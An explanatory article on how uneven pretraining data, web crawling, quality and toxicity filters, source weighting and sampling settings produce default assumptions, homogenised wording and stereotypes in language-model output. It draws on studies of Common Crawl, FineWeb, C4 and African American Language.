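# How Imbalances in Pretraining Data Shape the Default Framings, Phrasing and Stereotypes of Generated Text

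## What are default framings, homogenised phrasing and stereotyped content?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. Some languages, countries, topics and communities make up much of that text, while others hardly appear. Researchers have linked this imbalance to three patterns in what the models write. A default framing is a set of assumptions, categories or viewpoints that an answer adopts although nobody asked for it. Homogenised phrasing is wording, along with the ideas it expresses, that varies less between a model's answers than it would between answers from different people. Stereotyped content ties a social group to a fixed trait, role or storyline, or leaves the group out.

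The link to the training text is plausible, but a model goes through several more stages before release, and these can produce the same patterns.

### How a model comes to write

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. An illustration in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the phrase "so long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" has 0.33, and all other tokens share the rest. To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, and near 0 the software almost always picks the most likely token.

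The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in the pretraining corpus from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the tokens that actually came next would score higher. The model learns which tokens tend to follow others in the corpus, without separate instruction about what is true, fair or typical of the world. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model trained repeatedly on sentences like "The professor said that he", which comes to associate professors only with male pronouns. For open models, the corpus is mainly Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots, from which the developers' filters have removed text classed as duplicated, low-quality or toxic.

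Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity. This is a reasonable continuation, since lists of exercises contain similar requests one after another.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue next-token training on a much smaller set of instructions with suitable responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. An algorithm such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the better response more probable and the worse one less so. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm rewards successful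 attempts, often in subjects such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then post-trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Although post-training is much shorter, it comes last and is designed to shape how the model answers people.

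### What the patterns look like

Suppose a parent in Melbourne types "When does the school year start, and what should I buy?" The assistant replies that most schools go back in late August or early September, and suggests waiting for the Labor Day sales. That advice suits the United States, but Australian schools go back around the end of January. The prompt named no country, and the assistant assumed the United States without saying so. A default is whatever a model produces when the prompt leaves a choice open, such as a spelling, a country or a point of view. Someone at a school office would have asked where the family lived. Jurafsky and Martin note that current models tend not to ask such clarifying questions and instead proceed on wrong assumptions about the user.

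Default framings can also leave out viewpoints. An answer about whether a valley should have a dam can be accurate about jobs, cost and electricity but not mention the people whose family graves the reservoir would cover.

Suppose ten people each ask for a metaphor about time, and all ten get a river. Each answer is fine on its own, so none of them has reason to complain. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. When they plotted the 1,250 answers by meaning, two clusters stood out, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The temperature was 1.0, so a cautious sampling setting did not cause the narrowing. This narrowing is usually called mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on a few likely answers although many would be valid. Jiang and colleagues distinguish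 repetition within one model from sameness between models. The sameness between models is arguably the more awkward problem, because a user who switches to a rival company's product may get the same metaphor.

As an example of stereotyped content, suppose a user asks a model for a short story set in a hospital, with a surgeon, a nurse and a cleaner. The model names the surgeon James Whitfield, the nurse Emily and the cleaner Marisol, who grew up in Guatemala. A single story like this shows very little, because real hospitals do employ Guatemalan cleaners. It starts to look like evidence of a stereotype if the model keeps assigning the jobs by name and origin when the same request is run hundreds of times.

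Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, offer a tighter definition. They say language stereotypes a group when it presents the members as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats the trait in question as a mark of really belonging. Praise for a "model minority" meets this definition, and so do neutral generalisations. A bias audit (a systematic test for unequal treatment) will therefore miss many stereotypes if it searches only for insults or negative sentiment.

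Leaving a group out, which the literature calls erasure, is harder to establish because the evidence is an absence. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that anyone who alleges erasure has to specify what information the text should have reflected, which social or historical pattern it should not repeat, and what alternative text would have played the group down less. A news summary that omits people's nationalities has erased nothing if the original article never gave them. Without these points of comparison, almost any short text would count as erasure, because every short text leaves out nearly everyone.

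These categories overlap. If Marisol is the cleaner in ninety out of a hundred stories, the stories are both stereotyped and homogenised, and the hospital is quite possibly in the United States too, which would be a default framing. But each category is detected differently. A reader can spot a default framing in a single answer by noticing what the prompt left open. Homogenised phrasing shows up only across many answers, ideally compared with what many people would write. Finding a stereotype requires comparing how the model treats different groups.

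### Three kinds of imbalance

"Imbalance in the training data" can mean that there is little text about a group, that the wrong people wrote it, or that it mostly covers a narrow set of subjects. These problems occur separately more often than one might expect.

Quantity is the easiest imbalance to measure. According to *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which labels web text by region and topic, the amount of text on cultural subjects varies more than a hundredfold between regions. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of scarcity by having OLMo-7B, an older open model with a searchable corpus, complete sentences about the likely dinner or clothes of a neighbour from each of 110 cultures. The model named more dishes and garments with a documented tie to a culture when the corpus mentioned that culture frequently. For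 some rarely mentioned cultures, it named none. Across cultures, it fell back on items common everywhere, such as chicken or a T-shirt, and it also attributed items from one culture to another, such as kimonos to Korean neighbours.

Web pages seldom record their author's demographics, and the writer of a page containing the words "a blind person" may well be sighted. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, reasoned that a model told to answer as a member of some group would therefore tend to sound like outsiders imagining that group. They tested this on four models from 2023, using 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then measured which set of answers the models' text resembled.

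Four models, each playing a person with impaired vision, answered a question about what it is like to be one. Their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each model). When the models played a non-binary person, the same pattern appeared in 16 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

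White people had the highest score, 23 of 24, although they are far from scarce in American web text. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that White Americans rarely mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so the pages that do use the label are often written by others. The effect did not appear on some tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. But the result illustrates how a group can appear often in a corpus and still be described mostly by other people.

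Pretraining text can also be skewed in what it says about a group. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), an early critique of large language models, cites a finding by Hutchinson and others that texts discussing mental illness contain a disproportionate amount about gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction. Collecting more text of that sort would increase coverage of people with mental illness without improving how they are described. Extra data can fix scarcity but leave the other two problems unchanged or make them worse.

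### Why a default matters, and to whom

Some default is unavoidable. A reply that listed every country's school calendar would help nobody, and for an American parent the September answer is correct. But a default fills in something the prompt left unspecified, so the user does not see that a choice was made. The Melbourne parent will notice the September date but may not notice that advice about a child's reading level is based on American school grades. Saying where they live mainly helps users who already know that the answer depends on it. Writing in another language may not remove the default either. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes models as favouring Western contexts by default in other languages too.

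Stereotyping and erasure harm the people the text describes, whether or not they ever use the model. Researchers call this representational harm, and Corvi and colleagues say it lies in how such text further entrenches existing social hierarchies. The Melbourne parent experiences a quality-of-service harm instead, because the product works less well for Australians but doesn't demean them. Language is the broadest case of this second harm. Models generally perform worse in any language other than English, "presumably because English dominates the training data", as Jurafsky and Martin put it.

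A third harm has no individual victim. Each of the ten people with a river metaphor may be satisfied with it, but writing as a whole becomes less varied if thousands of essays use the same one. Surveys of user satisfaction would not detect this loss. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) treats it as a risk to variety in language, perspective and ways of reasoning.

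### The causal question

In early 2021, Bender and colleagues argued that a large training corpus is not necessarily a diverse one. Access to the internet is unequal, harassment pushes some people off the large sites, crawlers are less likely to reach blogs that few others link to, and filters then remove part of what remains. Each step favours the dominant viewpoint. Their critique addressed models such as BERT and GPT-3, before chat assistants with elaborate post-training had reached the public. Little stood between the corpus and the output of those earlier models, so the corpus was the obvious place to look for the source of the problem.

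The American school year may reflect the bulk of English-language web text. It may equally reflect human raters, since preference training often rests on North American norms, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). Or it may come from the system prompt, a block of instructions, hidden from the user, that the company places before the user's words. Any corpus of English would favour the river, an old and common image, but using it ten times out of ten is a stronger preference than most human writing shows, and post-training could have sharpened it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that post-training data can flatten a model's portrayal of a group of people into a single dimension.

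Outputs can also make a model look less biased than it is. After OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for a science of how training produces behaviour, use this case to show that pictures can become more varied while the model stays the same. They argue that each stage of training could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias, and that quantitative studies linking data to behaviour across all the stages are lacking. One of their open problems is what share of women the training data should contain if a developer wants an image model to show women in a given profession at the rate found in US labour statistics. Using that same share in the data does not work, and no current training method gives the desired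 result.

The question for each pattern is how much of it comes from the pretraining data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examines one default in the training data, the tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) and the finished output, and finds that American English has an advantage at all three stages. Most studies attempt less, but this finding does not yet show how much each stage contributes.

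A more direct approach is to give the same prompt to a base model and its post-trained versions and see when the pattern first appears. The kimonos offer limited evidence of this kind, because OLMo-7B was a base model and post-training cannot have produced them. The 2023 models that Wang and colleagues tested had all had post-training, so their results are consistent with the argument about web authorship but don't separate its effect from that of post-training. The comparison is also less clean with newer base models. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of Olmo 3's base training, so even its base model has had some training as an assistant.

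## Whose writing is in the training data, and whose is missing?

A sentence reaches a pretraining corpus only if somebody puts it online, a crawler fetches the page, and the text passes the developers' filters. The developers then decide how heavily to weight its source. Some writing is lost at every step, for different reasons.

### Who writes online

Developers treat a few well-known sites as models of good writing, which gives the people who write on them outsized influence. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) summarizes earlier research on who they are. Wikipedia's editors have a persistent gender imbalance and are less likely to come from rural areas, and a fairly small group writes most of the text. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

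Reddit matters because some corpora include pages based on its users' votes. OpenWebText, an open imitation of the corpus behind GPT-2, consists of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the 311,000 websites in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the Guardian supplying the most.

The wider web looks more commercial. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that had an "about" page and used those pages to work out who ran each site. Organisations ran about three quarters of them. Among the individuals, jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media were the most common. The most common country was the United States, followed by the United Kingdom. People with no business to advertise or portfolio to show have less reason to own a website. They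 may write a great deal every day, but mostly in private messages, which web crawlers don't collect.

### What the crawler collects

Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages. Each monthly crawl is a sample of the web that Common Crawl tries to make representative and diverse. But even a perfect sample of the web would represent the world's people poorly. A crawler also tends to miss blogs that few others link to, as Bender and colleagues noted, partly because of where it starts and how far it follows links. One older crawl, for example, started mainly from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains and followed links for at most six steps.

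About half of all websites are in English, though only around one person in five speaks it. W3Techs (2026), a survey of web technology, put English at 49.7% of websites in June, Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%, although roughly five times as many people grow up with Spanish as with German. These shares depend partly on which version of a multilingual site is counted. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts multilingual sites at 15% of the web.

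Common Crawl's language table counts the pages in each language. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* uses the table for a summer 2026 crawl to list 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. The 1.7 billion figure is rough, because Keenable could establish speaker numbers for only seven of the 122. The page shares are also uncertain, because they come from CLD2, a program that guesses a page's language, and the table uses only its first guess. The table therefore counts a page that is half Tagalog and half English under only one of those languages.

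It is harder to tell where pages come from. Common Crawl sorts them by the ending of the web address, such as .de for Germany or .br for Brazil. These are the shares in its crawls from early 2026, alongside approximate population shares.

| Address ending | Share of pages | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European countries | 29.70% | 9% |
| Asian countries | 8.89% | 59% |
| South American countries | 2.97% | 5% |
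| North American countries | 1.59% | 7% |
| Oceanian countries | 1.48% | 0.6% |
| African countries | 0.61% | 19% |
| .com and .net | 44.95% | cannot be placed |
| .org, .edu, .gov and others | 9.82% | mostly cannot be placed |

The African domain endings together hold little more than half as many pages as the Czech Republic's .cz, which has 1.10%. The North American row is misleading because few American companies use .us. Most American text is under .com, mixed with text from everywhere else.

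### Guessing a page's region

*FineWeb-CLaR* tries to do better on a much larger scale. It covers all 30.9 billion documents in two open corpora made from Common Crawl, the English FineWeb and FineWeb-2, which holds the other languages. The researchers' program infers a page's country from its address, without using the text. It first checks for an explicit setting such as "country=ca". If there is none, it consults a table of 1.3 million sites and sections of sites. The researchers built this table from a sample of Common Crawl records by checking which country each page's address and language settings pointed to. The program then looks for hints in the address such as "/jp/", and finally uses the country ending. It ignores endings like .tv and .ai, which sites all over the world use.

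This procedure found a region for 25.61% of the documents. English text is the largest part of the corpus and the hardest to place. The program could label 57% of the documents in an earlier version, which contained all of FineWeb-2 but only a small sample of the English text. The full version added 25.7 billion English documents, and the program could label only about 19% of them. The largest labelled group is English from Britain, with 1.33 billion documents. British sites often use .uk, which helps the program identify their region, so the group's size doesn't show that the British write more web pages than Americans.

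The more than hundredfold gap between regions in documents per person comes from these labels. Oceania, which includes Australia and New Zealand, has at least 719 million documents. Middle Africa, which runs from Chad to Angola, has roughly 30 million for more than four times as many people. Chichewa from Malawi, where it is the most widely spoken language, has 546 documents.

None of these labels identifies an author. An Egyptian may publish a recipe in Arabic at a .com address hosted on a French server. The researchers compared a sample of their most confident labels with the server's country and the locale declared on the page. The label matched the server's country for 21.9% of addresses and the declared locale for 41.4%. All three differed for 14.4%. The researchers treat the labels as weak evidence for auditing a corpus and warn against using them for claims about identity or community.

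A large number of documents doesn't guarantee many writers either. The researchers also sorted documents into groups by language and region, and in 34% of the groups they analysed, one website supplied more than half of the text. In 83 groups, all the text came from one website, usually a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation. A small language can therefore appear in a corpus even when most of its text is machine-translated.

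The dataset also labels text by subject, but these labels matched human labels, agreed on by two annotators, in only 22.4% of test cases. The regional totals are therefore much firmer evidence than any breakdown by cultural subject.

### How a quality filter learns what is good

Raw web text is full of spam, menus and repeated legal notices. Almost everyone who trains a model removes some of it, many with a quality classifier. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier OpenAI described for GPT-3 in 2020. They used 240 million words drawn equally from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as examples of good text, and 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl text as examples of bad text. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to tell the two apart from the words and short phrases in each document. It classified about 92% of new documents correctly.

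The classifier gives each new page a probability of belonging to the reference set, and developers discard low-scoring pages or sample fewer of them. Nobody defines good writing in this process. The classifier can learn only which words are more common in the reference set, and those words depend on subject and formality as much as on care or accuracy. A well-written page about somebody's Christmas dress shares much less vocabulary with the news than a page about a presidential election does.

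To see whose writing this favours, Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Trump and the election scored about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Articles written in the first or second person scored about five points lower. Newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, but each of these effects was modest, and an area's wealth mattered far less than an article's subject. Scores were one point higher where home values were twice as high, and all the school and neighbourhood measures together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

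The scores also matched other ideas of quality poorly. Articles from unreliable news sites scored as high as those from reliable ones. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters over pages from their 10.3 million websites and found that changing the reference set changed which pages scored highest. A classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to pages about universities, film and music, while one trained on OpenWebText gave high scores to pages about news and software. They then simulated strict and lenient versions of the OpenWebText filter. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, they kept 43% of the pages by game developers. When they removed only the bottom tenth, they removed 31% of the pages by home inspectors.

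The researchers expected the filters to keep organisations' pages more often than individuals', since organisations can afford editors, but nearly every filter removed organisations' pages more often. That counts against the idea that these filters simply select for professional polish.

Language detection is also a filter, though developers seldom describe it that way. To make an English corpus, they drop pages that a detector scores as not English enough. Lucy and colleagues started with pages that one detector had already scored as probably English, but CLD2 was still 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the low-scoring pages mixed English with another language. Others had English passages that the detectors misclassified because they were full of local names for people, places and products. Common Crawl's language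 table also relies on CLD2, so it may undercount this kind of English.

These two studies tested filters from models that are now several generations old. Some newer filters use a language model's ratings instead of a reference set. FineWeb-Edu's filter, for example, is a classifier trained on a Llama model's grades of pages for educational value. Such ratings may favor an even narrower range of writing than the reference sets did.

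### What harm filters remove

Other filters target toxic or pornographic text, to keep models from learning it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested how such filters affect mentions of different groups of people. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a 2024 web crawl, found the names of people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata. They sorted the people into Western men, Western women, post-colonial men and post-colonial women. Their "post-colonial" category includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Then they ran seven filters and counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed.

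The bluntest harm filter was a list of forbidden words that Google had used for C4, an early corpus made from Common Crawl. Deleting every sentence with a listed word removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, compared with 3.0% for post-colonial women and 1.6% for post-colonial men. A second word list and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of any group's mentions, usually a larger share for women than for men. Pornography is part of the reason for this gap, as pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

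The effect is consistent but small compared with the existing imbalance. Women made up about 21.5% of all mentions before any filtering, and by the study's figures, the C4 word list would lower that to about 21.2%. A quality classifier trained on OpenWebText removed far more text, cutting men's mentions by over 40% and women's by a third, which would raise women's share to nearly 25%. Women's low share of mentions is therefore probably due more to what people write than to the harm filters.

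This test counts people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it is weak evidence of how filters treat ordinary members of a group or text that a community writes about itself. It does show that filters disagree about which sentences are harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. Quality filters are no substitute for harm filters. The one based on OpenWebText removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged.

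### How sources are weighted, and what companies keep private

After cleaning the text, developers decide how many times the model will train on each source. Suppose Wikipedia supplies 1% of a corpus and other web pages supply the rest. If the model trains on Wikipedia three times and the other pages once, Wikipedia's share of the training rises to about 3%, which also increases its editors' influence on the model.

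Pretraining corpora differ widely in how much they draw on Common Crawl. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) lists the share of documents that come from it in a dozen open corpora. The share is 3% in the public portion of The Pile, 78% in Dolma and 100% in C4. Two models trained on "web data" may therefore have been trained on quite different text.

An early version of *FineWeb-CLaR* included only about one fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean appeared to have too little material on every cultural subject the researchers checked. The shortage disappeared when they restored the rest of the English, because the great majority of the text labelled as Caribbean is in English. A developer who cut back English to make room for other languages could lose most of the Caribbean text without noticing.

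For the best-known commercial models, outsiders cannot check any of this. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about filtering. The reports they read for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 mention no method for removing harmful text from pretraining data. The Gemma report describes Google's filtering method in a couple of general sentences. The audits therefore deal almost entirely with open corpora. The leading companies presumably start from much the same web text, but they may also license books and news, add text written by other models, or rebalance languages. An audit of C4 or FineWeb would not detect those changes.

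### One community in detail: African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English used by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people. It has its own grammatical rules. In "He be driving", for example, "be" marks a habit. Deas and colleagues searched 12 open corpora for African American Language and found that its share ranged from 0.007% of documents in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which they used as a baseline because it keeps only educational pages.

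Black Americans are around 13% of the United States population. That is too high a target for African American English's share of a corpus with writers from all over the world, especially since people who speak it at home often write in standard English. Still, its actual share is so far below 13% that no sensible adjustment for these factors would explain the gap.

The percentages depend on a classifier that other researchers had trained on Twitter posts to estimate how closely a text's wording matches that of different demographic groups. Deas and colleagues counted a document when the African American label was the most likely. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics then checked a sample of the counted documents from C4. They found features of the variety in 45% of documents with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those with a probability of 0.9 or more,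 so the classifier was wrong most often where the probability was highest. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and others included Hawaiian Creole.

The sample came only from documents with a probability of at least 0.5. These make up about 60,000 of the 280,604 hits in C4, so the error rate for the rest is unknown. The classifier will also have missed some documents, such as long articles in standard English with a few lines of dialogue. If the checked hits are representative, the true share in C4 is probably lower than the published 0.07%, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

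C4 also exists in a version made without the list of rude words, so the two versions can be compared. The list removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of the few that the classifier had labelled as African American Language. Some of that difference may reflect swearing in rap lyrics rather than the dialect itself.

The remaining text was often a poor record of how people talk. About 12% of the labelled documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts in which annotators found features of the variety, they judged that 51% had probably not come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, and others came from company accounts that used the style to sell something, with lines like "Ball out by clicking the link below." Wang and colleagues inferred from models' answers that outsiders write much of the text about some groups, and the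 annotators found something similar in the corpus itself.

The annotators also judged 28.9% of the texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. However, the three annotators agreed only slightly more than chance on appropriateness, and even less on stereotypes. Deas and colleagues deliberately defined both terms loosely because they wanted personal reactions. The figures show that some native speakers disliked a good part of what they read, but they don't reliably measure how common stereotyping is in the texts.

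Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. They ran the filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans and often taught as the standard. Thirteen filters gave lower scores to the documents in African American Language. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had been trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text.

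The way the researchers chose the documents weakens this result. They used the same classifier and required a probability of at least 0.8, but annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of its hits in that range in C4. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "African American" documents were keyword lists, which a good filter should reject.

A second test avoids this problem by using text of known origin: tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations with speakers of the variety. The test has no mainstream English for comparison, but 11 of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than the tweets and lyrics. So everyday speech might get through many filters reasonably well, but transcripts like these are scarce online. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects how the variety appears in a corpus more than filtering does.

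## How does a majority in the data become a default in the output?

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* reports that American spellings outnumber British ones by 77.3% to 22.7% in a sample of Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo-7B. A model that reproduced this split would still write "colour" fairly often, but in practice a majority of that size can become close to a rule. Training makes the model reproduce the majority, and sampling settings can then enlarge it. The model also learns the less common alternatives less well.

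### Training rewards matching the corpus

During pretraining, the cross-entropy loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The training algorithm lowers the average loss over the whole corpus.

Suppose that after a certain stretch of text, the corpus continues with "color" 77.3% of the time and with "colour" the rest of the time. If q is the model's probability for "color", the average loss at that point is

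L(q) = −0.773 ln q − 0.227 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.773/q = 0.227/(1 − q). This gives q = 0.773 and a loss of 0.54. An even split would raise the loss to 0.69. A probability of 95% for "color" would raise it to 0.72, because every "colour" would then add a large loss. Exaggerating the majority therefore raises the loss, as ignoring it does. With any number of options, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies.

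Real models only approximate this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that base models should come fairly close. If scaling all the answer probabilities above some threshold up or down together would lower the loss, training is not finished, since a large network can easily learn such a simple adjustment. Once training has settled, the total probability of those answers should roughly match their share of the training text. This property is called calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found the base model well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning less so.

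Calibration in this sense doesn't require a model to match every frequency. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave all possible texts the same probability would also be calibrated. We can therefore infer little from the argument about any single rare option.

### What an open prompt leaves undecided

The frequencies that matter depend on the text so far. A page that has already used "colour" will probably use it again, so the overall split hardly matters there. An open prompt could come from many kinds of page, and the frequency of an answer is an average over them:

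P(answer | prompt) = sum over kinds of page of P(kind | prompt) × P(answer | kind, prompt)

Suppose a parent in Melbourne asks a model when the school year starts, without mentioning where they live. In this invented example, 70% of the pages where such a question might appear are American, 20% are British and 10% are Australian. American and British schools both go back around the start of September, so the model gives that answer about 90% of the probability and late January about 10%. Adding "in Melbourne" to the prompt moves nearly all the weight to the Australian pages. The model had already learned the Australian dates but gave them little weight without the location.

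Asking for a particular variety of English works less completely. In the study that produced the spelling figures, GPT-4o gave short factual answers in English, and a classifier labelled 79% of them American. When the request specified British English, the share fell to 45%. For StableLM-2, a much smaller model from a British company, it fell only from 74% to about 70%. An instruction can shift the default only if the model has learned what the instruction implies.

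### How sampling enlarges a majority

If software sampled directly from the probabilities in the spelling example, "colour" would appear 22.7% of the time. Many systems change the probabilities first. At temperature T, the new probability of option i is

p_i^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all options j)

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2. Squaring 0.773 gives 0.598, and squaring 0.227 gives 0.052. Dividing each by their total gives about 92% and 8%, so the odds rise from 3.4:1 to 11.6:1. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

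| Setting | "color" | "colour" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Temperature 1 | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 85% | 15% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at a low temperature can make the most likely option the default even when it is far from a majority. Suppose one metaphor has a probability of 10% and 90 others have 1% each, with each metaphor a single token. At a temperature of 0.5, the first metaphor's probability rises to 53%. At 0.25 it rises to 99%, which leaves about 1% for the other 90 combined.

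The formula applies to one token at a time. An American spelling near the start of an answer makes later American spellings more likely, so an early choice can determine which variant the rest of the text uses.

Top-p sampling removes unlikely options altogether. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value p, and draws only from those (*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, 2022). Suppose a model completes a sentence about dinner with chicken at 60%, rice at 25% and fish at 11%, while eight local dishes have 0.5% each. With p set to 0.95, the software keeps only the first three, which already total 96%, and scales them up to 62.5%, 26% and 11.5%. It discards all eight local dishes. Without the cut-off, about one answer in 25 would have named a local dish.

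The two settings can also combine. With p at 0.9 and the temperature unchanged, both spellings can appear. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "color" rises to 92%, which exceeds p, so "colour" can no longer appear.

Cutting off the tail is useful because a language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however absurd it would be as the next word, and the chance of picking an absurd one grows with the length of the text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, found that text sampled without a cut-off was less probable than human writing and of lower quality, while text generated by always seeking high probability was less varied than human writing. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that discarding tokens below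 a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is a possible continuation in the true distribution. But this may also discard good tokens, because a cut-off based only on probability can remove an unusual dish along with a nonsense word.

Sampling settings explain only part of the sameness in generated text, since the river metaphors appeared even at a temperature of 1. Preference training can concentrate probability on fewer answers before sampling begins. Corpus frequency alone does not predict which answers models converge on.

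### What is rare is learned less well

The explanation so far covers options that the model has learned and only has to rank. The model may not have properly learned much of the long tail, the many things that each appear rarely in a corpus.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves. The counts were rough, since only a third of 300 hand-checked documents contained enough to answer the question.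 But accuracy also fell when the researchers retrained a smaller model without the counted documents.

They extrapolated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters, several million times its actual size, to match people on the rare questions. That projection now looks wrong. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated what a model has stored from what it can recall when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to where the fact appears and had it supply the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models passed this test for 95–98% of the facts.

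Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly as large a share of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages (94.5%) as from the most-viewed fifth (99.5%). But when asked ordinary questions about the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-viewed. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

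This makes failures on long-tail facts look more like the Melbourne problem than like missing knowledge. A strong model may store a rare fact but produce it only when the prompt resembles the page it came from, which an open prompt seldom does. However, every fact in the test appeared in Wikipedia, so none was as obscure as a dish that only a few local blogs mention. The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists cultural knowledge among the areas where failures persist even in larger models.

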